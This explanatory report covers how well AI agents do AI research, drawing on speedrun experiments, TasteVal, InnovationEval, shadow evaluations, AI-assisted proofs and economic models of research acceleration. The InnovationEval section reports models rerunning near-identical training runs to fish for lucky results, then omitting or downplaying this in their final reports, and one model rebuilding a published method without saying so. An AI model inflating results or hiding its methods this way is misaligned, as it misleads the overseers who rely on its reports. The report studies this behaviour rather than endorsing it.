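Without a critic, knowledge of what the settings meant made the average design 12.3% faster and cut simulator calls by 70%. This is one of the clearest measurements of how much knowledge helps an agent. The agents chose how many calls to make, so the reduction gives only a rough compute multiplier.

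The transcripts show the agent using that knowledge. Its largest single improvement came from noticing that it could increase one setting with almost no extra chip area. It also made mistakes that only someone with a theory would make. It once concluded that the caches were larger than necessary and shrank them, but the chip became slower, and the agent abandoned the theory on the next turn. When the variables were anonymous, the agent just kept track of which values had scored well.

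With a critic, the two best designs differed by only 0.8%. Sharan and colleagues suggest that a critic and real names help in the same way, since each gives the agent a reason to look in one place rather than another. The problem also has broad plateaus, where many designs are almost equally good. Once either kind of help has led an agent to a plateau, further advice can't improve the design much.

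On average, the gap between the two forms fell from 101 microseconds to 37, which left the anonymous version about 5% slower. Of that 64-microsecond drop, 39 came from better results with anonymous variables and 25 from worse results with real names. Comparing only the best designs hides this, because either version is likely to reach the plateau at least once in six tries. There were only five or six runs of each kind, and Sharan and colleagues think the problem may be too easy. Allowing fewer simulator calls would make a better test, because the agent couldn't make up for a lack of knowledge by trying more designs.

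### The apple-picking model

Agents in these experiments made quick gains early on, then slow progress or none. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR explain this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. In their analogy, an agent is like a cheap robot that picks fast but can reach only the lower branches, while people pick slowly but can reach the top.

Suppose that agents can find a share $\lambda$ of all the remaining improvements. People find improvements at a rate $r_H$ per dollar and agents at a rate $r_A$. After spending $x_H$ on people and $x_A$ on agents, the share nobody has found is

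$$\lambda\, e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\, e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The first term represents the easy improvements, which both agents and people can find, and the second represents the hard ones, which only people can find. Spending more on agents doesn't shrink the second term.

If agents are cheap enough, the best plan is to spend on them first and switch to people once an extra dollar finds equally much either way. That happens at

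$$x_A = \frac{1}{r_A}\left[\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \ln\left(\frac{r_A}{r_H} - 1\right)\right]$$

For example, suppose agents can reach 30% of the improvements. For each $1,000 spent, people find about 1% of all the remaining improvements, while agents find about 10% of those remaining within their reach. Agents would then find nearly three times as much as people with the first $1,000. After $13,500 has been spent on agents, further money is better spent on people. By then, agents have found 22% of all the improvements, which would have cost about $25,000 with people alone. Doubling the spending on agents would find only another 6%, while spending the second $13,500 on people would find nearly 10%.

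The model also predicts that each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, not a lasting increase in its rate. A better agent finds the improvements that earlier agents couldn't, and afterwards people go on finding the same proportion of what is left as before. In practice the jumps may be hard to tell apart, because companies release new models so often.

*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) cites as evidence for a sharp limit that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

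Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their model leaves out the new low apples that people's discoveries can create for agents, the help that agents give people, and the scarce compute that experiments need. The definition of a low apple is also circular, since it is whatever an agent can pick. If an agent stops improving, one can always say the remaining apples were too high. The model is testable only if it predicts how much more an agent will find.

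### How far a budget goes

METR based a measurement on the model called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and people would make the same amount of progress. Agents would make more progress than people only on budgets smaller than this. In the example, the horizon is about $34,000, and either could find 29% of the improvements with that amount.

To measure it on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR first estimated what people's progress costs. The two contributors it interviewed had spent about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. From this and estimates for the other records, METR calculated that each 1% took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. Each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

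A 1% gain took about the same effort throughout as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which is what the apple-picking model assumes for people. The contributors attributed this to their tools and intuition improving while good ideas became harder to find. The estimate is rough, and it leaves out work on the papers they drew on and one contributor's roughly 500 hours of thinking and discussion.

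METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and up to five days to improve on the 78th record. Runs that started from an earlier record had been misleading because the models already knew some of the later improvements and applied them. METR found no sign that the models knew of any improvements made after the 78th record.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their code, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's rate, people would have produced these gains for about $3,750 and $2,500, so by the end of a $10,000 run the agents had cost more than people would have. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would be cheaper but wouldn't raise the total gain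 much.

The horizons depend strongly on the estimate for people:

| Assumed cost of a 1% gain by people | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of them, which accounted for 50–60% of the speedup. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading training data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring where time was being lost. The maintainer rejected tricks fitted too closely to the exact target, such as stopping as soon as the loss touched 3.28. The rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 variants, many of them permutations of the same few settings.

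Agents have also helped set official records. By April 2026, four of the speedrun's records credited an AI system along with a person, as METR found in its review of the contest:

| Record | AI system | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Faster training across several chips |
| 60 | Locus | Combined two operations to save memory traffic |
| 69 | Aster | More efficient memory access |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate and shorter texts early in training |

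Station also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months without anyone noticing. All four records imported or adapted existing techniques, and none introduced a deep idea. That fits the model but is a weak test of it. About a third of recent records were inventions, so four picked at random would include none about 20% of the time. Nobody has published how many attempts these systems made or how much people guided them.

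### What would count against the model

The model would fail if agents' returns fell no faster than people's. METR's runs are ambiguous about this. The newer AI models' gains kept growing roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added a similar amount. If some improvements are out of agents' reach, the gains should eventually stop. But the simplest model of undirected search also predicts logarithmic growth when the quality of ideas has an exponential tail, even if agents can reach every improvement. Runs with much larger budgets would show whether the curves flatten.

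The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because METR compared single agents working for a few days with a community of 38 contributors who shared ideas over many months. One person working alone on the same code might run out of ideas too. A fairer test would give individual people and agents the same starting code and budget, or let many different agents build on one another's work as the contributors did.

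The most direct test is to run the same agent again on code it has already improved. The model predicts that the second run will find much less. Autoresearch's second round cut the training time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, about three-quarters as large a gain as the first on a log scale. That seems like more than the model predicts, but Karpathy explained on Hacker News that he had told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun's code. The agent did more tuning and added new parts to the network, some of which helped. The second round therefore drew on ideas that people had already found in another project. A second round with the original instructions would be a cleaner test, and a large gain from it would be strong evidence against the model.

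## Whether AI systems have research taste and new ideas

METR's runs on the speedrun tested an agent's ideas and coding together, so an agent that fell behind may have had poor ideas or written bad code for good ones. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal, released in October 2026, to measure judgment alone by giving every researcher, human or AI, the same programmer.

### Judgment with the coding held fixed

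TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, including choosing training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and interprets the results but can't write or run experiment code. Another agent, the Coder, is always Claude Opus 4.8. It carries out each experiment on a single H100 chip and reports the results without giving advice. Two more AI models check the messages between them so that the Researcher doesn't dictate code and the Coder doesn't suggest ideas. A run ends when the experiments have used 40 hours on the chip or 120 hours have passed.

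The tasks are secret, to keep solutions out of future training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they didn't use. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million to train a tiny model. The score is the model's loss on clean text, averaged over the languages. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share and filters nothing, as a baseline for later selections. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher also has to decide how often to repeat scarce text.

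Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and the same budgets as the models. The experts first did 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task, which is harder to beat than a typical expert's attempt.

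The main measure is the compute multiplier, here the GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score divided by the GPU hours the model needed. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the expert reaches a final score after 40 hours and the model reaches the same score in 20, so the multiplier is 2. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the worse of the two final scores. If a model used all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert had reached after 10, its multiplier would be 0.25.

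The multiplier applies to time on the same hardware. A lab with twice as many chips could run more experiments side by side, but it wouldn't get more rounds of learning from results. The multiplier also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore report final scores too, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

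### A fast trend and a slow one

They tested 20 models, with six runs per task. The table gives a selection.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
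| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 matched the best experts with less than half of their experiment compute. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model can be far better than the expert on one and far worse on another. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's multiplier.

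The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break.

The published results suggest a simpler explanation for the sudden speed-up than the arrival of a new ability. Across the 17 leading models from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier roughly doubles with each extra 0.18 of final score, and a single straight line fits this relationship closely ($R^2$ ≈ 0.96). We would expect this if scores rise with the logarithm of compute, so that late improvements take far more experiments than early ones. A score that doubles every 14.6 months grows by larger and larger amounts, so the multiplier would double faster as models improve. It would take about 15 months to double for a model at a quarter of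 the expert's score, and less than four months for a model level with the expert.

Steady improvement in results could therefore produce most of the acceleration. The acceleration still matters to a lab short of compute, because the lab needs fewer hours to reach a given result. But there is no evidence in the final scores that models began to do research differently in December 2025.

### Better choices among known ideas

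To find out whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe with adjusted settings. A "composed" one combines published components in a way nobody had published, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one component, and an "invented" one contains a component that isn't in the literature. Claude could search the web for earlier work.

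None of the 540 sampled submissions was an invention. If even one submission in 180 were an invention, a sample of that size would have only about a 5% chance of containing none. There were also no inventions among about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful tenth of runs.

The experts invented nothing either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so these results don't show that people have new ideas while models don't. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to develop a new idea, or the tasks may reward good combinations more than new ideas. The speedrun's contestants did invent components, but they worked for months.

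Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most of those from better runs were composed. At most one in 30 submissions from any model before GPT-5.6 Sol was modified. The strongest models therefore beat experts mainly by choosing and combining known methods well, which is research taste as defined here and doesn't require invention. Fleming and Sorenson, who treat every invention as a combination of components, might use a looser definition of a new idea than Jaffe and Sherburn do.

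More thinking also reduced the number of hours needed. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then had it work while experiments ran, by making it write at least 200,000 tokens between one experiment and the next unless the current one finished first. This version cost 53% more and was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary one at maximum effort, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain.

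These results are evidence that the models' reasoning can replace some experiments, because undirected search would gain nothing from extra thought between trials. In the transcripts, the version that had to keep thinking often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop early, which may be how the reasoning helped. It also searched the literature much more widely, so part of any gain may have come from finding more of other people's methods.

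Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately with 1,173 experiments from the main runs. They gave a model the task, the proposed experiment and the earlier results from the same run, and asked it to predict the new score. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.21, because training is noisy. The best models have closed half of the gap between those two errors, but progress is slow, with error falling by about 0.05 a year. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

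The multiplier rose roughly eightfold between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, in less than a year, while forecasts improved only slightly. These results can be consistent because, in the earlier formula for choosing, a small gain in a judge's correlation with the truth can be worth as much as having many times more ideas. A researcher also doesn't need the exact score to know that one direction is better than another. But the remaining forecast errors are large enough that the models still have to run most experiments to learn the result, so their research is far from being driven by understanding.

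The experts remained better at dealing with noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts who did best began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

### Taking the score away

Every TasteVal task comes with a fast, reliable score, which researchers on real problems often have to build for themselves. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation examples and told the Researcher that a score existed but not how they calculated it. On those tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

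With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts who set the standard had seen the score. Both models responded sensibly by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Much of the models' efficiency seems to depend on having the right score to improve, and better models are better at building a substitute.

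### An attempt to rediscover a published method

InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, directly measures whether AI systems can invent new techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours, 75 times the TasteVal budget, to develop a new technique for the later stages of training. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access, and SDPO came out too recently to be in their training data.

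GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. It also made training much slower, so at equal training time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until one came out well by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. In its transcript, Fable 5 gave the aim of the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report touched on them only briefly, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report altogether. A lab using these agents would have to repeat their experiments before trusting the results, which would use up some of the time and compute the agents were supposed to save.

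Owen and Bye also tested two models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but dropped it after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when it was given the paper's text. Access to the idea was therefore not enough, which fits Branwen's argument that good ideas often need many attempts before they work.

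The 15% figure is a flawed comparison with people, because the testers picked SDPO after it had been published as a success, and nobody knows how many other teams worked on similar problems and found nothing as good. In terms of the earlier models, the test compares an agent's single draw with the best of many human draws. A human researcher with the same instructions and 3,000 GPU hours would probably have fallen short of SDPO too, though perhaps by less. The test shows that these agents can't yet produce a good paper on demand, but not that they are worse than an average researcher.

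### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further and gave agents research questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would any submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

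The authors gave the agent's papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Neither its engineering nor its initial ideas explained the low scores. The agent ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines with almost no human help, and both sets of authors found its initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own first approaches.

The agent went wrong when it ran into difficulties with its ideas. In the persona project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small tests with artificial data. It then spent the rest of the time on a paper arguing that no method of this kind would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

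Weak tests can easily mislead a researcher in this way. If a small test detects a working idea only 30% of the time, it will miss six out of six working ideas 12% of the time. A careful researcher would have retested the most promising ideas on better data, and the agent could have afforded to, since both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

The agent also had plenty of criticism to learn from. It had a copy of the model review its drafts about fifteen times, and the reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agent responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but it never started again with a different approach. A model can see immediately from its TasteVal score whether its last change helped, but an agent whose examples are criticized as "hand-picked" has to think of a better study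 before it can learn whether the objection still holds.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw many of the same failures. This time the agent had the opposite budget problem: it spent all $3,000 in about two days and left almost 100 hours unused. Leading models also misjudged their resources in *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), where an agent had to work out a hidden judge's preferences. They improved with more access to the judge but didn't make full use of the access they had.

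Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answers in mind. The core team acknowledges that it is known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into superintelligence. The team published the reviews and surveyed 12 collaborators in advance. Their median forecast was only a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering, since nearly all of them had predicted errors that the agent couldn't resolve.

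The agents in the shadow evaluations started with attractive claims but dropped them when the data disagreed, rather than inflate their results. Such restraint isn't typical. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a review of 135 AI-written papers. Of these, 114 had integrity defects, and none met all of the scientists' criteria.

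### How all three results can be true

| Test | What the agent received | Standard of comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A problem, a quick score and a programmer | The best expert with the same budget | Compute multiplier of 2.3 |
| InnovationEval | A method to improve and a score | A published success | 15% of the improvement |
| Shadow evaluations | A research question | The bar for a leading conference | 2 out of 6 |

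The tests used different models, but newer models explain only part of the difference in results. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in the other two studies, also scored below the best experts on TasteVal. Fable 5's result is hard to interpret because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test it. But GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had higher multipliers than the experts on TasteVal and still couldn't match SDPO, even with knowledge of the paper.

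The three tests differ more in their standards. On TasteVal, the experts had the same 40 hours as the models. The other two tests compared an agent's few days of work with papers that took months. The TasteVal experts submitted no inventions either, so the result doesn't show that they could have matched SDPO in 40 hours.

TasteVal's rules also prevent several of the mistakes that agents made elsewhere. The Researcher has to use the whole compute budget, so it can't stop early. Its final score comes from examples it never sees, so re-running an experiment until it gets lucky is much less useful. All researchers share one Coder, so none can lose because a rival writes better code. These rules make TasteVal a cleaner measure of judgment about experiments, but an agent working alone also needs the skills that the rules keep from affecting the score.

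A simple account fits all three. Current agents are good at choosing the next experiment when they promptly get a score for the last one. They are poor at deciding what the score should measure, noticing that a whole approach has failed, and working on an idea until it succeeds. A fairer version of InnovationEval would test this account by giving several human researchers the same instructions and the same 3,000 GPU hours. If most of them also reached about 15% of SDPO's gain, the gap between people and agents would be much smaller than it now appears.

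### What the new proofs show

Mathematics provides strong evidence that AI systems can produce deep ideas, though the results so far could suggest otherwise. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the way students learn takes about $n^3$ steps. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true answer to be 2.

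The result consists of a method that needs only about $n^{2.25}$ steps and a proof that no method can do better. A program could in principle find such a method by trying many and keeping the fastest. But no number of trials can establish that it is the best possible, because that takes an argument covering every method, including those nobody has thought of. The answer also contradicted what many experts believed, so the system can't simply have repeated the prevailing opinion.

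Other proofs involved more help from people. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is good evidence of what a person and an AI can do together, but it doesn't show how much of the central idea was Claude's.

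Some of the new mathematics looks much more like the speedrun. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches using a technique from 2006 raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). A new record or theorem therefore does not always involve a deep idea, and each has to be judged by how people or programs reached it.

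*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* disputes the objection that a proof merely recombines what the model read in training. It argues that training on checked answers is a real process of variation and selection, in which a model tries many things and training strengthens the ones that work. If so, trial and error is harder to separate from insight than the scale from undirected search to understanding suggests. A model may go straight to a good argument because it made millions of failed attempts during training. Human mathematicians also learn from failures that never appear in their papers.

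### What carries over to machine learning

The proofs show that some AI systems can have deep ideas. Whether this ability helps with machine learning depends on how researchers in each field find out they are wrong.

A program can check a proof step by step and gives the same result every time, so an agent whose argument fails learns exactly where and can keep the parts that hold. But a disappointing loss from a training run could mean that the idea is bad, that the learning rate doesn't suit it, or that the seed was unlucky. The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on their ideas when they got results like this. An improvement to a small network may also disappear in a large one, whereas a finished proof stays true at every size.

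Trying another network design also costs more than trying another proof, which takes only the compute to run the model and the checker. The network has to be trained, and Allen-Zhu's larger comparisons cost about $100,000 per run. A budget that covers a million proof attempts may cover only a few hundred serious experiments.

These differences also affect training, since developers can reward a model automatically for correct proofs but not for good research questions. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gives possible reasons why AI discovery might move faster in some fields than in others, including how much developers spend on training for a field and how costly that training is. It also cautions that companies may keep improvements to their algorithms secret, which would make machine learning seem to advance more slowly than it does.

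Some parts of machine learning are enough like mathematics to benefit directly. One is making existing code run faster, because a program can time the code and check that its output hasn't changed. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, members of the team behind the shadow evaluations expect rapid progress on tasks with such clear signals, but doubt that these tasks are enough for AI research to automate itself.

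Theory is another candidate. A system that can prove a lower bound for matrix multiplication might also derive the exponents of scaling laws, or work out which measure of step size suits an optimizer. But a theorem helps only if its assumptions hold for real networks, and Kosson and colleagues questioned whether µP's do. Researchers still have to measure networks to find the right assumptions, and a proof checker can't test whether those assumptions hold.

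The exponent of 9/4 describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become arbitrarily large, so the theorem doesn't by itself speed up the matrix multiplications in today's networks.

### Choosing the question

AI systems have now solved some famous problems, but people chose those problems, in some cases more than a century ago. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested whether models can choose good questions themselves. Their field is American politics, where no score settles which study is better. They asked 19 models to propose studies, each with an important causal question and a convincing way to answer it. The models saw summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who had been Hall's adviser. Doctoral students and AI models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was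 which.

GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all leading models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder's designs more than half the time. Earlier models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which makes it hard to separate the policy's effect from other differences. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which some accident of law or timing makes otherwise similar places differ. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, so part of the models' advantage may come from methods that have since become standard.

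The models' questions did worse, with graders expecting to learn substantially more about politics from Snyder's. The split matches the results from AI research, where agents are strong once somebody has set the problem. But Hall and Myers also found that the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. They suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. That can't fully explain the gap, since the graders didn't know who had written each proposal.

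Because the graders disagreed, it's unclear what a model would have to learn to choose better questions, so developers can't easily train that skill. The disagreement makes it hard to show that experts have the skill themselves. The AI safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study also often disagreed about which proposals were better. Nobody has carried out the studies the models designed, and they need that test because the AI-generated ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment lost their advantage at that stage.

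## How the answer changes estimates of research acceleration

If AI systems take over AI research, labs will have far more research labour but not far more computers to run experiments on. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI progresses with AI doing the research than it would without. This acceleration depends on how much a lab gains from extra research labour when it can't run many more experiments.

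### Labour and compute in one equation

Economists use production functions, formulas that turn amounts of several inputs into an amount of output. Here the output $R$ is the research a lab completes in a year, and the inputs are research labour $L$ and experiment compute $C$. If we measure all three as multiples of today's amounts, each starts at 1. A popular choice is the Cobb–Douglas function:

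$$R = L^{0.4}\, C^{0.6}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that research output scales with labour to the power of 0.4 when experiment compute is fixed. Then 10% more labour gives about 4% more research. If a lab replaces each researcher with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, labour rises 900-fold and output rises by a factor of $900^{0.4}$, or about 15.

In a Cobb–Douglas function, enough labour can always make up for missing compute. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 1 for Cobb–Douglas and 0 for inputs that work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, the function becomes

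$$R = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{L} + \dfrac{1}{C}}$$

Now 900 times as much labour only doubles output. The term $1/L$ falls almost to zero, but $1/C$ stays at 1, so no amount of labour can raise output above 2.

Suppose the AI researchers also have better taste, and choose experiments so well that each is worth five of today's. This compute multiplier of 5 has the same effect in the equation as five times as much compute, so output rises about 10-fold instead of 2-fold.

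| Increase in labour | Easy substitution | Poor substitution | Easy substitution, better taste | Poor substitution, better taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.3× | 3.5× | 2.9× |
| 4× | 1.7× | 1.6× | 4.6× | 4.4× |
| 10× | 2.5× | 1.8× | 6.6× | 6.7× |
| 100× | 6.3× | 2.0× | 17× | 9.5× |
| 900× | 15× | 2.0× | 40× | 9.9× |

With 900 times the labour, better taste multiplies output by 5 if labour is a poor substitute for compute, but by only 2.6 if it is a good one. Taste therefore matters most when compute is the bottleneck. The table also shows why we don't yet know from experience which formula is more accurate. Their estimates are nearly the same when labour doubles, but differ more than sevenfold when it rises 900-fold.

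The best attempt to estimate the elasticity gave two opposite answers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, found in its main model that labour and compute substitute easily for each other. An alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave an elasticity of about zero. At zero, 900 times as much labour would add nothing. Whitfill and Wu had little data on wages or labs' research compute, and they plan randomised trials to get a better estimate.

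### Why trial and error leaves compute as the limit

In undirected search, a lab with 900 times as many researchers gets 900 times as many ideas but can't test any more of them. Its best result depends on the number of tests, so the extra ideas don't improve it. Extra labour would still help in other ways, such as by catching bugs before they waste a run or stopping hopeless runs early. But once the lab has removed that waste, the number of experiments it can run limits how fast it makes progress.

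The lab can use the extra ideas if it has some ability to judge them. By the earlier formula $r M_N$, a judge with a correlation of 0.4 who picks one idea out of 10 does about as well as the best of two random tests. If the judge picks from 9,000 ideas, the result is 1.53 standard deviations above average, as good as the best of ten random tests. Each experiment is then worth four or five times as much, close to the fivefold gain assumed in the table. With a correlation of 0.2, the same extra ideas make each experiment worth less than twice as much, and with a correlation of zero they add nothing.

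Taste therefore lets labour substitute for compute. If a lab full of AI researchers had poor taste, its progress would roughly follow the poor-substitution formula, even if it could generate unlimited ideas.

Understanding can save more compute by replacing trials with a calculation, as µP does for learning rates. A theory that explained which small-scale results hold at large scale would also let the lab replace large tests with small ones. At the earlier rate of 85 small runs per large run, such a theory could multiply the number of useful tests by far more than five.

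The 900-fold increase in labour also assumes that AI can do all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives an upper limit on research capacity when some tasks still need people, however much compute the lab gives its AI researchers:

$$\text{maximum capacity} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here $L$ is the human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ now measures how easily one research task substitutes for another. With σ = 0.5, automating 90% of tasks can raise capacity at most 100-fold. A 900-fold increase requires automating at least 29 of every 30 tasks. If choosing which problems to work on makes up a tenth of research and AI systems can't do it, the 100-fold limit keeps the lab far below the labour in the example.

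### Five researchers' estimates

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. It asked them to imagine a scenario very similar to the worked example, with 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. Unlike in the worked example, experiment compute kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies had separate computers to run on.

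| Researcher | Normal progress | Time it would take instead | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5× |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5× |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3× |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3× |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20× |
| 4 | 3 years | about 4 months | 10× |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3× |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3× |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10× |

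All of these are far below 900, and most of the researchers said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run. One said their lab already had a backlog of experiments waiting for machines. The growth in compute also makes long-range speed-ups harder, because ten years of ordinary progress includes ten years of that growth, and a lab that tries to fit the same progress into two years gets only two years of compute growth.

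The researchers disagreed most about how much more a lab could learn from each experiment. Researchers 1 and 5 thought that better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by 10–15%, while Researchers 3 and 4 guessed twofold to fivefold. The gap was even wider for running experiments at smaller scales whenever possible, which Researcher 1 thought would give a 5% speedup and Researcher 3 a tenfold one.

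Those who expected small gains gave reasons that fit the earlier evidence. One thought that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could, and that noise in the results limits how much better a choice can be. Another warned that some methods, such as training on human feedback, work only at large scale. That method helped GPT-3 but might not have helped GPT-2. One researcher who expected larger gains suspected that the value of experiments follows a power law and that better researchers would pick more of the most valuable ones.

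The poor-substitution formula can roughly convert these views into compute multipliers. With very abundant labour, output is about twice the compute multiplier. Researcher 3's speed-up of 20 would then need a multiplier of about 10, while a speed-up of 2 would need no improvement in taste.

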